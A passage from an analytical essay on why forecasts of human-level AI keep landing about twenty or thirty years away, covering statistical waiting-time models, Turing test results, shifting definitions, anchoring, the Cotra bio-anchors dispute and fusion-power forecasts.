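The hazard rate per researcher-year is then a/(b + H), which falls as failed effort piles up. To get the hazard rate per calendar year, multiply it by the number of researcher-years added per year:

h = a/(b + H) × dH/dt

If b + H grows at a constant rate g, then dH/dt = g(b + H). The two factors of b + H cancel, so h = a × g, which doesn't change.

With a = 1 and growth of 5 per cent a year, the hazard rate stays at 5 per cent a year and the mean wait is exactly twenty years. Each year without success makes the problem look harder, but the field grows just fast enough to offset this. The total b + H doubles about every fourteen years, and each doubling has an even chance of producing human-level AI.

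This route to a constant waiting time is the most favourable to the forecaster, because they don't need to know how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. At the start, the median effort required is b and the mean is infinite, yet the mean wait stays at twenty years.

The growth rate is also plausible. Davidson cites an estimate that the effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3 per cent a year from 1930 to 2014. With a = 1, sustained growth at that rate would give a constant mean wait of 23 years. For AI itself, he prefers to use the growth in peer-reviewed papers, about 11.4 per cent a year over the two decades to 2019, which would give 9 years. Other sources imply rates from 3 to 21 per cent, or waits from 33 years down to 5. So growing effort can explain why a forecast stays constant, but not why the wait would be twenty years in particular.

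The argument has two weak points. The first is that annual effort has to keep growing for as long as AI fails to arrive. If effort levels off when the hazard rate is 5 per cent, the median wait is 20 years at that point and lengthens by one year for each year that passes without AI. The mean wait becomes infinite. Davidson expects the number of AI researchers to level off eventually, and a forecaster who agrees with him should already be giving a mean longer than twenty years.

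The forecaster must also know a. If a is 0.2 instead of 1, a doubling of b + H has only a 13 per cent chance of being enough, and the mean wait is 100 years. Someone unsure between these values should move towards the lower one as doublings pass without success, so their waiting time grows again. The forecaster now needs to be as confident about the chance of success per doubling of effort as they previously had to be about the hazard rate per year.

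Davidson's preferred definition of a trial takes this uncertainty into account. One trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years so far, and each trial has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. When total effort grows exponentially, every year contains the same number of trials, so the waiting time lengthens much as it does with calendar years. He also tried counting each researcher-year as a trial, which leads to the constant hazard rate derived above once H is large. He rejected this definition because, even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort had failed, the model would still give the same probability of AGI in the next year.

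That objection is right about a permanently constant waiting time but less convincing over the period that matters here. A thousand years of 5 per cent growth would multiply research effort by more than a billion trillion, so no forecaster will ever face that case. Over seventy years, research effort grows only about 33-fold, and a forecaster who was fairly sure of the value of a could keep giving nearly the same answer.

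The choice of input also changes Davidson's probabilities. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 per cent with calendar years, 8 per cent with researcher-years and 15 per cent when a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Combining these approaches and giving some weight to AGI being impossible, he gets 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. An exponential prior with a mean of twenty years would give 55 per cent by 2036. Davidson deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems have become, so his figures are only a starting point for a forecast.

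### Do inventions behave like repeated trials?

Except for the model with hidden steps and the priors stated directly over dates, these models treat research as a series of draws from the same lottery. Some research is like that. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments for his electric lamp, with little idea beforehand whether each would work. But no workshop in ancient Greece could have made an electric lamp, however many materials it tried, and inventors had been building less practical lamps for decades before Edison's. Early attempts at an invention usually have almost no chance of success because they depend on parts that don't exist yet, while later attempts have a much better chance. If AI is like this, the hazard rate rises over time and a constant waiting time is a mistake.

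Davidson accepts that independent trials are unrealistic and gives three replies. One is that a forecaster can start counting trials later, say in 1966, to leave out the years when success was impossible. He concedes that this is crude, since the chance of success wouldn't jump from zero to its full value all at once.

He also built models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, either in any order or one after another. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. When he set them to give the same chance of AGI within the first hundred years as the simple model, the yearly chances came within a factor of two of each other after 20 to 50 years. This is because the models are updated only on the fact that AGI hasn't been achieved yet, so after several decades there may be only one step left.

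His last reply is that the trials are unnecessary, because only the resulting probability distribution over the effort required matters. He argues that any other reasonable distribution with the same inputs would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, but he calls this argument inconclusive and says he examined only a few alternatives.

These replies are good enough for his purpose of finding out whether the chance by 2036 is nearer 1 per cent or 20. They are less helpful for judging whether the waiting time stays constant, because doubling the hazard rate cuts the wait from forty years to twenty. The models also disagree about direction as well as size, since in the early decades the waiting time grows in the simple model but shrinks in a model with several steps.

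A forecast can combine hidden steps with uncertainty about how fast researchers complete them. Suppose the four hidden steps from before share a hazard rate, and the forecaster gives that rate a gamma prior with a = 3 and b = 10. Each step still takes five years on average, so the mean wait starts at 20 years. It falls at first because researchers have probably completed some of the steps, then rises because the lack of a result suggests that the steps are slow.

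| | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait in years | 20 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 30 | 44 |

For the first two decades, the forecast wait stays between about 17 and 21 years. This forecaster could honestly say "about twenty years" in 1956, 1966 and 1976 while being unsure of the hazard rate, and without relying on growing effort or treating research as a lottery. By 2026, the same prior gives a wait of 44 years.

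## How progress, new obstacles and changed definitions move the waiting time

The priors in the previous section change only when another year passes without human-level AI. Forecasters also learn from papers, new systems and changes in research budgets. If someone's answer stays at twenty years through all of this, it is natural to suspect, as AI Impacts did, that they aren't paying attention to the evidence.

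An innocent explanation for a constant waiting time is that progress can uncover work nobody knew about. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, yet it lacked the general intelligence even to play checkers, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out. Anyone who had thought winning at chess required general intelligence learned that it didn't, and that most of the work remained.

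In a more recent example, Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, wrote in January 2026 that AI agents were surpassing human experts on one-shot tasks but still did worse on long, open-ended projects. She attributed this partly to their being poor at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Those weaknesses would have been easy to overlook when systems couldn't do the short tasks either.

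Suppose a forecaster says human-level AI is twenty years away, and the next five years of research complete five years of known work but uncover five years of new work. The forecaster should then say "twenty years" again. They have taken the new evidence into account, and the progress and new obstacles happened to cancel out. But this justifies a constant answer only if the forecaster had also allowed for better news.

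### A breakthrough or an obstacle

Suppose a forecaster's mean wait for human-level AI is 20 years, and they see three ways the next five years could go. It might arrive, on average halfway through the period. Otherwise there will be either a breakthrough, after which they would expect to wait another 8 years, or an obstacle, after which they would expect to wait another 25.9 years.

| Next five years | Chance | Mean wait afterwards | Mean date, in years from today | Change in the date | Chance × change |
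|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives | 10% | none | 2.5 | 17.5 years earlier | −1.75 |
| Breakthrough | 45% | 8 years | 13 | 7 years earlier | −3.15 |
| Obstacle | 45% | 25.9 years | 30.9 | 10.9 years later | +4.90 |

The last column adds up to zero, so today's forecast of 20 years is coherent. Given the other figures, the sum is zero only if the forecast after an obstacle is 25.9 years. A forecaster who would forecast a 30-year wait after an obstacle should forecast about 22 years today.

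If the odds are the same in each five-year period, the chance of three obstacles in a row is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 9 per cent. The forecast date would then have moved later at every review, so a single record of receding dates can be the result of bad luck rather than a mistake by the forecaster.

A small change to the example can make the forecasts exactly constant. If an obstacle leaves 20 years instead of 25.9, and a breakthrough leaves 13.9 instead of 8, the average is still 20. A forecaster who starts in 2000 and meets three obstacles will then say "twenty years" in 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015. Someone who pays no attention to the field could say the same, but a breakthrough would have changed this forecaster's answer.

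Bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the record gets longer. The chance of ten obstacles in a row, spanning fifty years, is about one in 2,900. The forecaster should start to doubt the 45 per cent estimate long before then. If they initially gave even odds to the chance of an obstacle being 45 per cent or 80 per cent per period, then after three obstacles in a row they should think the higher figure is 85 per cent likely to be right.

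A forecaster who privately expects obstacles also cannot treat them as bad luck. If they think an obstacle has an 80 per cent chance, and arrival and a breakthrough 10 per cent each, the waits in the table give a mean of about 26 years, so they should forecast 26 years now. If they are certain that the next five years will bring an obstacle, they should forecast 31 years.

### What forecasters can expect of their own forecasts

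Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, discusses this principle in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. A coherent forecaster can often predict the direction of a change, as with a mean date that moves later in most years. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99 per cent sure that a candidate has won an election expects to be 100 per cent sure after reading the newspaper, but a 1 per cent chance of dropping to zero balances the likely rise.

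His main subject is how worried people should be about an AI catastrophe, and he uses his own mistake as an example of breaking the principle. He had published a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 per cent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, which together implied a chance of about 8 per cent if such AI did exist. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science and strategy, he realised that he would be much more worried than that. He had failed to take into account what he would think in a future he considered likely.

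Forecasters of human-level AI may ignore a likely breakthrough or obstacle until it happens. Someone might say "twenty years" while thinking a breakthrough quite likely, and shorten the forecast only once it occurs. Forecasters can avoid this by naming the breakthrough or obstacle now, writing down the expected wait with and without it, and checking that the average, weighted by probability, matches today's forecast.

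Coherence also limits how far a forecast is likely to move. Carlsmith points out that you should see at most a one in *x* chance that one of your probabilities will grow *x*-fold. If you give human-level AI a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, you should see at most a one in ten chance that you will ever raise that estimate to 50 per cent.

A similar limit applies to the waiting time. Suppose someone's mean wait was twenty years in 1960, and they say "twenty years" again in 2026. Their mean date is now 2046, 86 years after the first forecast. In 1960 they could have given at most a 20/86, or 23 per cent, chance to ending up with a mean date that late, because a higher chance would have pushed their original mean above twenty years. This holds whatever their prior and whatever news they expected. A critic who knows only the two forecasts can therefore call the outcome unlikely, but can't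 show that the forecaster was incoherent.

People who don't trust their future judgement are an exception. Carlsmith mentions someone with a phobia of flying who knows they will think a crash far more likely once they are on board. They shouldn't raise their estimate while still at home. Likewise, a forecaster who knows they overreact to impressive demonstrations has no reason to move their predicted date in anticipation of the next one.

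The principle also doesn't require anyone to defend an old estimate. Carlsmith thinks a person whose earlier estimate was badly wrong should just say "oops" and change it.

### When the words change their meaning

So far the event has stayed the same. A waiting time can also remain constant because people change what they are waiting for.

Suppose that in 1990 forecasters call a machine human-level if it passes test A, which they expect in 2010. By 2000 test A looks close and less impressive, so they use the term for a harder test B, which they expect in 2020. By 2010 machines have passed test A on schedule, and "human-level" means test C, expected in 2030. The forecasters have said "twenty years" three times, although the expected date for each test has stayed the same. We can't explain or fault this record with calculations about breakthroughs and obstacles, because it combines forecasts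 of three different events.

Carlsmith gives some reasons why people might restate a target once machines meet it. One is the attitude that "it's not real AI if you can actually do it", which he thinks may be fading. Another is that a feat can turn out to be weaker evidence than people expected, as with chess. He also suspects people imagine a milestone happening in a world stranger than their own, so when it happens in an ordinary week, they feel it can't be what they had in mind.

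Only the second of these reasons is about what the machine can do. The Turing test is the best case for judging how strong that reason is.

### Machines that pass the Turing test

Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70 per cent of the time was specific enough to check. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a simple version of his test, in which each participant talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

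The next year, the same two researchers ran the stricter version, in which the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at once and has to decide which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 of these games, played by 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Some of the models were prompted to act as a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang and wrote very short messages.

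| System | Interrogator chose the machine as the human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than guessing, and only the two models given a persona reliably met that standard. Turing's threshold, at most 70 per cent correct identifications, is easier to meet, and four of the six systems met it overall. Roughly the result he predicted for a five-minute imitation game has therefore happened, about 25 years after his date of 2000, so the waiting time is now zero for anyone who meant exactly that event.

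Hardly anyone concludes from this that human-level AI arrived in 2025. The usual reply is that the test was a poor proxy for what people meant by human-level AI. Turing thought that questions and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", but interrogators with five minutes don't go far into them. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and does not measure intelligence directly.

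*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) goes further and calls Jones and Bergen's experimental design flawed. It argues that no machine should be able to pass for a person better than people do, so the best possible score is 50 per cent. On that view, 73 per cent suggests that the interrogators were relying on misleading clues. Jones and Bergen do have an answer to the charge that the models won by superficial tricks alone, because a machine could win a game only by seeming more human than a real person. That makes the result impressive as imitation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 could do people's intellectual work.

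The reply about poor proxies is therefore a good one. Philosophers were arguing by 1964 that fallible judges might make the test too easy, so critics didn't invent the reply after machines passed. People who held that view all along haven't changed what they are forecasting. Someone who accepted the test as the definition until 2025 and then dropped it may have learned something true about intelligence, but their earlier forecasts were about a different event.

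### A forecasting question with written criteria

Writing the criteria down beforehand should prevent this, and the forecasting site Metaculus offers a good trial of how well it works. One of its questions originally had the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest;
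- score at least 90 per cent on the Winograd schema challenge, which tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous word refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

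According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had met the first three requirements and only the Atari game was left. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. But these are three different models, and the question requires a single system to meet all four requirements.

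The Turing test is also less settled than Mollick's list suggests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, an online essay from the GPT-4 era, describes the finals of the Loebner Prize. Four judges each questioned a chatbot and a person for 25 minutes, and the chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the median game lasted 4.2 minutes and the interrogators weren't experts. GPT-4.5 can't be entered for the prize, because the last contest took place in 2019. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous".

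The main question was still open in 2026, when the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. So even written criteria leave room for argument about whether the event has happened, though much less than the phrase "human-level AI" does.

The title has changed too, and is now *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A separate, harder question covers the first "general AI system". In October 2025 the median date was October 2027 for the weakly general system and June 2033 for the general one. A reader who looked up "artificial general intelligence" under the first question's old title, and later looked up "general AI" and found the second question, would have seen a date almost six years later even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

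The forecast date also depends on which "Turing test" is meant. Seven months after Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4.5 had passed a five-minute test, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) still put the first pass of that harder version in May 2029.

### Fix the event before measuring the slip

Definitions can become easier to meet as well as harder. In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester set three criteria for artificial general intelligence: teaching itself new skills, collaborating and building software tools. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester later announced that such systems exist and accused others of shifting the definition towards superintelligence. Cotra, by contrast, thinks the term "practically begs to be watered down", and denies that the systems of early 2026 could match people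 across nearly all intellectual work.

To avoid the argument, Cotra proposes a different milestone: AI systems and machinery that could keep running and copying themselves if every human died. She thinks they will more likely than not exist within ten years. This milestone is much more demanding than human-level AI because the machinery would have to include mines, chip factories and power stations, so her forecast can't be compared with anyone's AGI forecast to measure how far the expected date has moved back.

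A slip in the forecast date means something only if both forecasts are about the same event. Forecasters should define what a system must do and who will judge it before they know which systems will pass. Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, did this when they bet at ten-to-one odds on a list of tasks. One reader objected that some of the tasks, such as Pulitzer-level writing, went well beyond what he would call AGI. He may be right, but anyone can still track the date of a bet on an overly hard event.

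When people have good reason to adopt a new definition, they can keep forecasting the old event too. Suppose someone predicted in 2010 that human-level AI would arrive in 2030, and in 2020 predicts 2040 under a stricter definition. The forecast appears to have slipped by one year per year. If in 2020 they also predict 2032 for the original event, the forecast for that event has slipped by two years in ten, or 0.2 years per year, and the other eight years come from the new definition.

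## Signs of anchoring, incentives and motivated reasoning

A forecaster may keep saying "twenty years" for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, perhaps because the number is familiar or because it suits them. A careful forecaster could publish the same series of forecasts, so we have to look for other differences between the two.

### Why people might settle on a few decades

Anchoring means starting from a familiar or suggested number and adjusting it too little. Twenty and thirty are round numbers, and thirty years is roughly a generation. If anchoring explains the pattern, forecasts should cluster at round waiting times regardless of the year they were made, and people who have just heard "thirty years" should give answers closer to thirty than people who haven't.

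Round numbers alone are weak evidence of bias, because people also round honest estimates. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 and rounds the wait to the nearest ten years will say "thirty years" from 2015 to 2025 without changing the date. By 2030 the wait is only twenty years, so rounding can't explain why they would still say "thirty".

*Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes Bostrom's reasons for calling twenty years a sweet spot. Two decades is near enough to attract attention but far enough away to imagine a string of breakthroughs. Technologies that will reshape the world in under fifteen years probably already exist as laboratory prototypes, so a forecaster who names an earlier date may have to point to one. Twenty years may also be about what remains of a forecaster's career, which limits the damage from being wrong. Armstrong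 and Sotala described a similar incentive to choose a date soon enough to make one's work relevant but too late for anyone to refute the prediction before one retires.

If people choose dates just after their own retirement, a 35-year-old should predict a much longer wait than a 55-year-old. AI Impacts found a near-zero correlation between age and waiting time, which is weak evidence against this career explanation. The result isn't evidence against the idea that forecasters want attention, because that desire should affect people of all ages.

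*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* warns that people can find a motive for any predicted date after the fact, and asks readers to work out which date would best serve a forecaster who didn't care about the truth. One reader compared AI forecasters with stock-market analysts, who also want to make an impact and hold a defensible position, but had never seen an analyst give an explicit forecast more than ten years ahead. These analysts rarely suffer for wrong forecasts and can advertise the correct ones. So the same motives may favour forecasts of five years in finance and twenty in AI. Incentives can also favour later dates, since some AI researchers remember the field's failed predictions and want to look respectable.

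Muehlhauser offers an explanation that doesn't involve self-interest. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems rash without a clear path to the technology, and more than 50 seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. This would spread forecasts across that range, which fits the wide scatter in the old predictions better than a fixed preference for twenty years does.

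Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) parodies reasoning that explains why people give medians like thirty years but doesn't justify them. An invented character thinks a thirty-year median expresses as much uncertainty as anyone could reasonably have. The character considers a longer median overconfident because it implies that AI probably won't arrive within thirty years, and a shorter one overconfident because it implies that AI probably will.

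Yudkowsky replies with a median of 50,000 years. That distribution is far more spread out, but it implies roughly a 99 per cent chance of no AI in the next thousand years, which hardly anyone would call modest. Admitting ignorance therefore isn't a reason to choose thirty years over other medians. The character's argument also works equally well in any year, so someone who accepted it would have said 1990 if asked in 1960, and 2000 if asked in 1970.

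Selection can keep public forecasts about twenty years ahead even if every forecaster is unbiased, because optimists are more likely to join the field and exciting claims get more attention. We would then expect surveys to give later dates than public statements. In a very rough comparison, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* found survey dates 0 to 23 years later. It also compares AGI researchers with other AI researchers and concludes that selection probably shifts the median by a few decades at most. This could still be a large effect, since the typical wait is only a few decades.

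### Did Cotra repeat the thirty-year answer?

The best-documented accusation of this kind concerns Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI would probably have to be about as clever as people. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the report in *Biological Anchors* (2022), on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

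She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. She based this on six "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain does while growing up, or the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. These two gave about 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ operations, and the other four fell in between. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. Then she estimated how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies would increase their spending, and worked out when someone could afford the training.

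Yudkowsky objected that 2050 was about thirty years away, citing Platt's law that any AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. His essay is a dialogue, and he wrote Open Philanthropy's lines as well as his own. When the Open Philanthropy character mentions an assumption that better algorithms will halve the computation needed every two to three years, Yudkowsky says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced thirty years so exactly.

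Alexander shows how such tuning could work with a joke about a Victorian scientist. He reasons that because the moon travels through space, people will reach space once they can build ships as big as the moon. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long, and he puts the moon's size at 350,000 metres, so ships must double in length 10.8 times. The recent doubling time is 15 years, but he rounds it up to 18 because the latest ship may be an outlier, and gets 2052 exactly. With 15 years he would have got about 2020. The method is hopeless with either figure, but a reasonable-sounding adjustment still moved the answer by more than thirty years.

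Platt's law doesn't fit past forecasts very well. Alexander notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and Kurzweil in 2001 each gave a date 22 years ahead. (Kurzweil's date was 2023, not the 2029 for which he is better known.) Vinge's "within thirty years" does fit, but Vinge knew about Platt's complaint and may have been joking.

Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, compared the law with AI Impacts' collection of predictions. A regression line through all of them implied a wait of more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020. When he excluded predicted dates after 2100, a cut-off he admitted was arbitrary, the law fit better and the median wait was 25 years. But that cut-off allows waits of up to 140 years in a forecast from 1960 and only 80 years in one from 2020, so it is more likely to exclude a long wait if the forecast is recent.

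Alexander considered two weaker versions of the law. The first, that the average forecast date moves back by about one year per year, seemed roughly true to him from 1960 to the present, but not clearly true after 1980. The second, that estimates tend to be about thirty years away, also seemed roughly true, but he didn't find it damning, since any collection of forecasts has some typical wait. He was unsure whether the gap between 25 years and Cotra's 32 was enough to clear her of suspicion.

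The coincidence favours anchoring by at most about six to one. In the lognormal curve fitted earlier to the old predictions, about one prediction in six falls between 25 and 35 years. Even if an anchored forecaster were certain to land in that range, Cotra's 32 years would be only about six times as likely under anchoring as under an ordinary draw from the curve. That would raise an initial suspicion of anchoring from 10 per cent to about 40 per cent. This limit is rough because the curve was fitted to real predictions, which may include anchored ones.

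### What the coincidence leaves untouched

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said that his own median was 40 years, and that several people he knew had drawn medians of 15 years or less from the same report. So readers of the report didn't have to conclude "thirty". But the reply also supports Yudkowsky's argument, because it confirms that the answer depends heavily on choices the method doesn't settle.

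Karnofsky thought a fairer criticism would have been that Cotra's forecast fell suspiciously in the range of "a few decades", where AI forecasts have been for a long time. He still didn't think this undermined her argument, because if transformative AI arrives around 2060, as he expected, "a few decades" would have been a good answer for much of the recent past. Moravec's 1988 forecast would then look impressive beside the common view that nothing of the kind was close. This defence depends on transformative AI arriving around then, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that. But it does show that resembling earlier forecasts is a fault only if those forecasts were bad.

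Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents reply, more convincingly, that the same method would have pointed to about 2050 in any earlier year. If so, someone using it in 1990 would have forecast a wait of sixty years, and Cotra got thirty only because she wrote in 2020. Her model would then have a date slip near zero, contrary to Platt's law. But a test on earlier years is only as reliable as its inputs, and Yudkowsky suspects that people choose them with hindsight.

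Platt's law gives readers a reason to distrust Cotra's judgement at the points where she had to guess, but it doesn't refute any step of her calculation. Readers can examine those guesses directly, and once they have, the forecast's thirty-year wait gives them little further reason for distrust.

Six years later, Alexander did this in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her big mistake was expecting the efficiency of algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when it improved by about 200 per cent, according to figures from the research group Epoch. She had also ignored the growing length of training runs, but this mattered less. Overall, she expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

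Yudkowsky had mocked this parameter, so he was suspicious of the right one, but that doesn't show that Cotra chose the figure to reach thirty years. She said that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and that many readers would want to change her assumption. Her main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad task. Later research suggested the opposite adjustment, because it found faster progress on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like this.

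If growth in effective computation stayed constant, using 68 per cent instead of 30 would have moved her median from 2052 to about 2047. Critics could still have accused her of forecasting "about thirty years", and the date would still have been far too late by Alexander's reckoning, so most of the error came from her evidence rather than her adjustment.

The recalculated date calls for some caution. John Crox put the Epoch figures into Davidson's later version of the model, which accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander remarks that 2030 matches the current mood. In 2022 he worried that Cotra's date matched everyone else's, and the same worry applies here. The measured growth rates are good evidence that the old inputs were wrong, but only the arrival of the predicted AI could confirm the new date.

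Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He predicted that new methods would make Cotra's kind of calculation useless, and Alexander thinks nothing that drastic had happened by 2026. But Yudkowsky also argued that her dates were too late, and Alexander thinks he was basically right about that.

### Four questions for a forecaster

The dispute suggests how to investigate a repeated answer without guessing at anyone's motives. For each question, the table gives the result that would be worrying and its limits.

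| Question | Worrying result | What it suggests | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chance given to the near future fit a wait that stays the same? | No | The forecaster can't coherently plan to keep repeating the number | That today's forecast is wrong, since they may intend to shorten it |
| Do the reasons change while the number stays? | Yes | The number doesn't come from the stated reasons | That the number is wrong, since changes can cancel out |
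| Can the forecaster name evidence that would move the number, and say by how much? | No | Others can't tell the forecast from a habit | That it is a habit, since experts can't always explain their judgement |
| Does the answer vary with what the person stands to gain? | Yes | Motives or selection may affect the answers | Which of these is at work, or who is right |

Cotra's probabilities committed her to shortening her predicted wait if nothing happened, so a critic can't accuse her of planning to say "thirty-two years" for ever. Someone whose median is always 32 years away must give transformative AI a 21 per cent chance of arriving in the next 11 years, and she gave it only 10 per cent. If 2031 came without transformative AI or any other news, her median would move to about 2058, 27 years later.

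The most suggestive evidence about changing reasons comes from Muehlhauser's conversations with forecasters. He sometimes seemed to change someone's mind about part of their argument, such as how to interpret past failures or how much the field's small early budgets mattered, but their overall estimate rarely changed much. He suspected that the reasons they had discussed were not what produced the estimate, and he acknowledged that the same might be true of his own forecasts. Because the conversations were informal, we can't infer from them how common this is.

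A forecast can also stay nearly the same for legitimate reasons. Alexander tried changing several of Cotra's inputs at once. He put more weight on the anchor based on a human childhood, cut the maximum spending on training from 1 per cent of national income to 0.1 per cent, and made algorithms improve faster but computing get cheaper more slowly. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of the changes worked in opposite directions. Someone who heard only the list of changes might have suspected him of protecting a favourite date. Changing one input at a time and asking the forecaster to predict the result beforehand is a more informative test.

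Cotra does well on the question about evidence. She published a spreadsheet so that readers could change her assumptions and see the effect. By 2022 her own median was 2040, so her expected wait had fallen from 32 years to 18 in two years. A forecaster who always said thirty years would have given 2052 in 2022. Still, a large revision doesn't prove that evidence caused it, because someone who copies the people around them also revises when they do.

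Yudkowsky is harder to test. He declined to name a median year because he thought it would do more harm than good, and said only that his behaviour seemed to imply one well before 2050. This may be sensible if he distrusts such numbers, but without them nobody can calculate how far his predicted date has slipped or check whether he keeps giving the same waiting time.

Self-interest is the easiest bias to allege and the hardest to test. Alexander mentions critics who say AI forecasters choose dates too distant for anyone to check, and others who say they choose early dates because they want to live forever. Critics can make at least one of these accusations about most dates, and neither would have led them to the faulty growth rate. The blogger Nostalgebraist came much closer by asking which inputs the model depended on, and noticed in passing how little research supported the one for algorithms.

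Comparing people with different interests is also difficult because they usually know different things. A company founder may be optimistic because she needs investors, because she has seen unpublished results, or because only an optimist would have founded the company. A better test is to compare the same person's answers in different settings, such as a speech to investors and an anonymous survey. If the date is consistently earlier in the speech, differences in knowledge or temperament can't explain the gap.

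### Fusion power

Muehlhauser suggested comparing AI forecasts with old forecasts of other technologies. Fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, is an obvious choice because people have long joked that it is always thirty years away.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that mentioned a waiting time. They separated estimates for the first plant to supply electricity to the grid from estimates for the first commercial plant. They fitted a curve to the grid estimates and concluded that the joke was "proven wrong, technically speaking". The table adds the dates their figures imply.

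| Year | Waiting time on the curve | Implied date | Date slip over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | 0 |

The joke is nearly true of the decade from 2002 to 2012. Before that, the predicted date moved back almost two years per year, and afterwards it stayed at 2040. But someone who compared only 1992 with 2022 would find an average slip of 0.95 years per year and conclude that fusion had always been a little under twenty years away. That is a good reason to check the years in between before calling a waiting time constant.

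The data are weaker than the decimals suggest. The curve's value for 1992 depends on a single estimate from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". Takeda and colleagues also counted jokes as forecasts, reasoning that people who repeat a joke probably share the feeling behind it. By a generous count, 13 of their 49 estimates are versions of the joke. One comes from a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away, but they recorded it as a forecast of fifty years.

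Without these jokes, a straight line through the remaining 15 estimates for commercial plants falls by about six years per decade, compared with 4.3 in the published analysis. Chance would still produce a slope that steep nearly one time in four. The slopes of the published straight lines for both kinds of plant could easily be due to chance too, though the curves, which rise and then fall, fit significantly better.

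The data show signs that forecasters favour certain numbers. Of the 41 estimates that give a single figure, 30 are multiples of ten. Part of this is ordinary rounding, and the jokes add to it. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026), another collection of fusion forecasts, calls any forecast of more than 60 years a "shot-in-the-dark" projection, which illustrates Muehlhauser's point about the upper limit. If researchers expect that reaction, those who privately think fusion is a century away have a reason to say fifty years or give no forecast.

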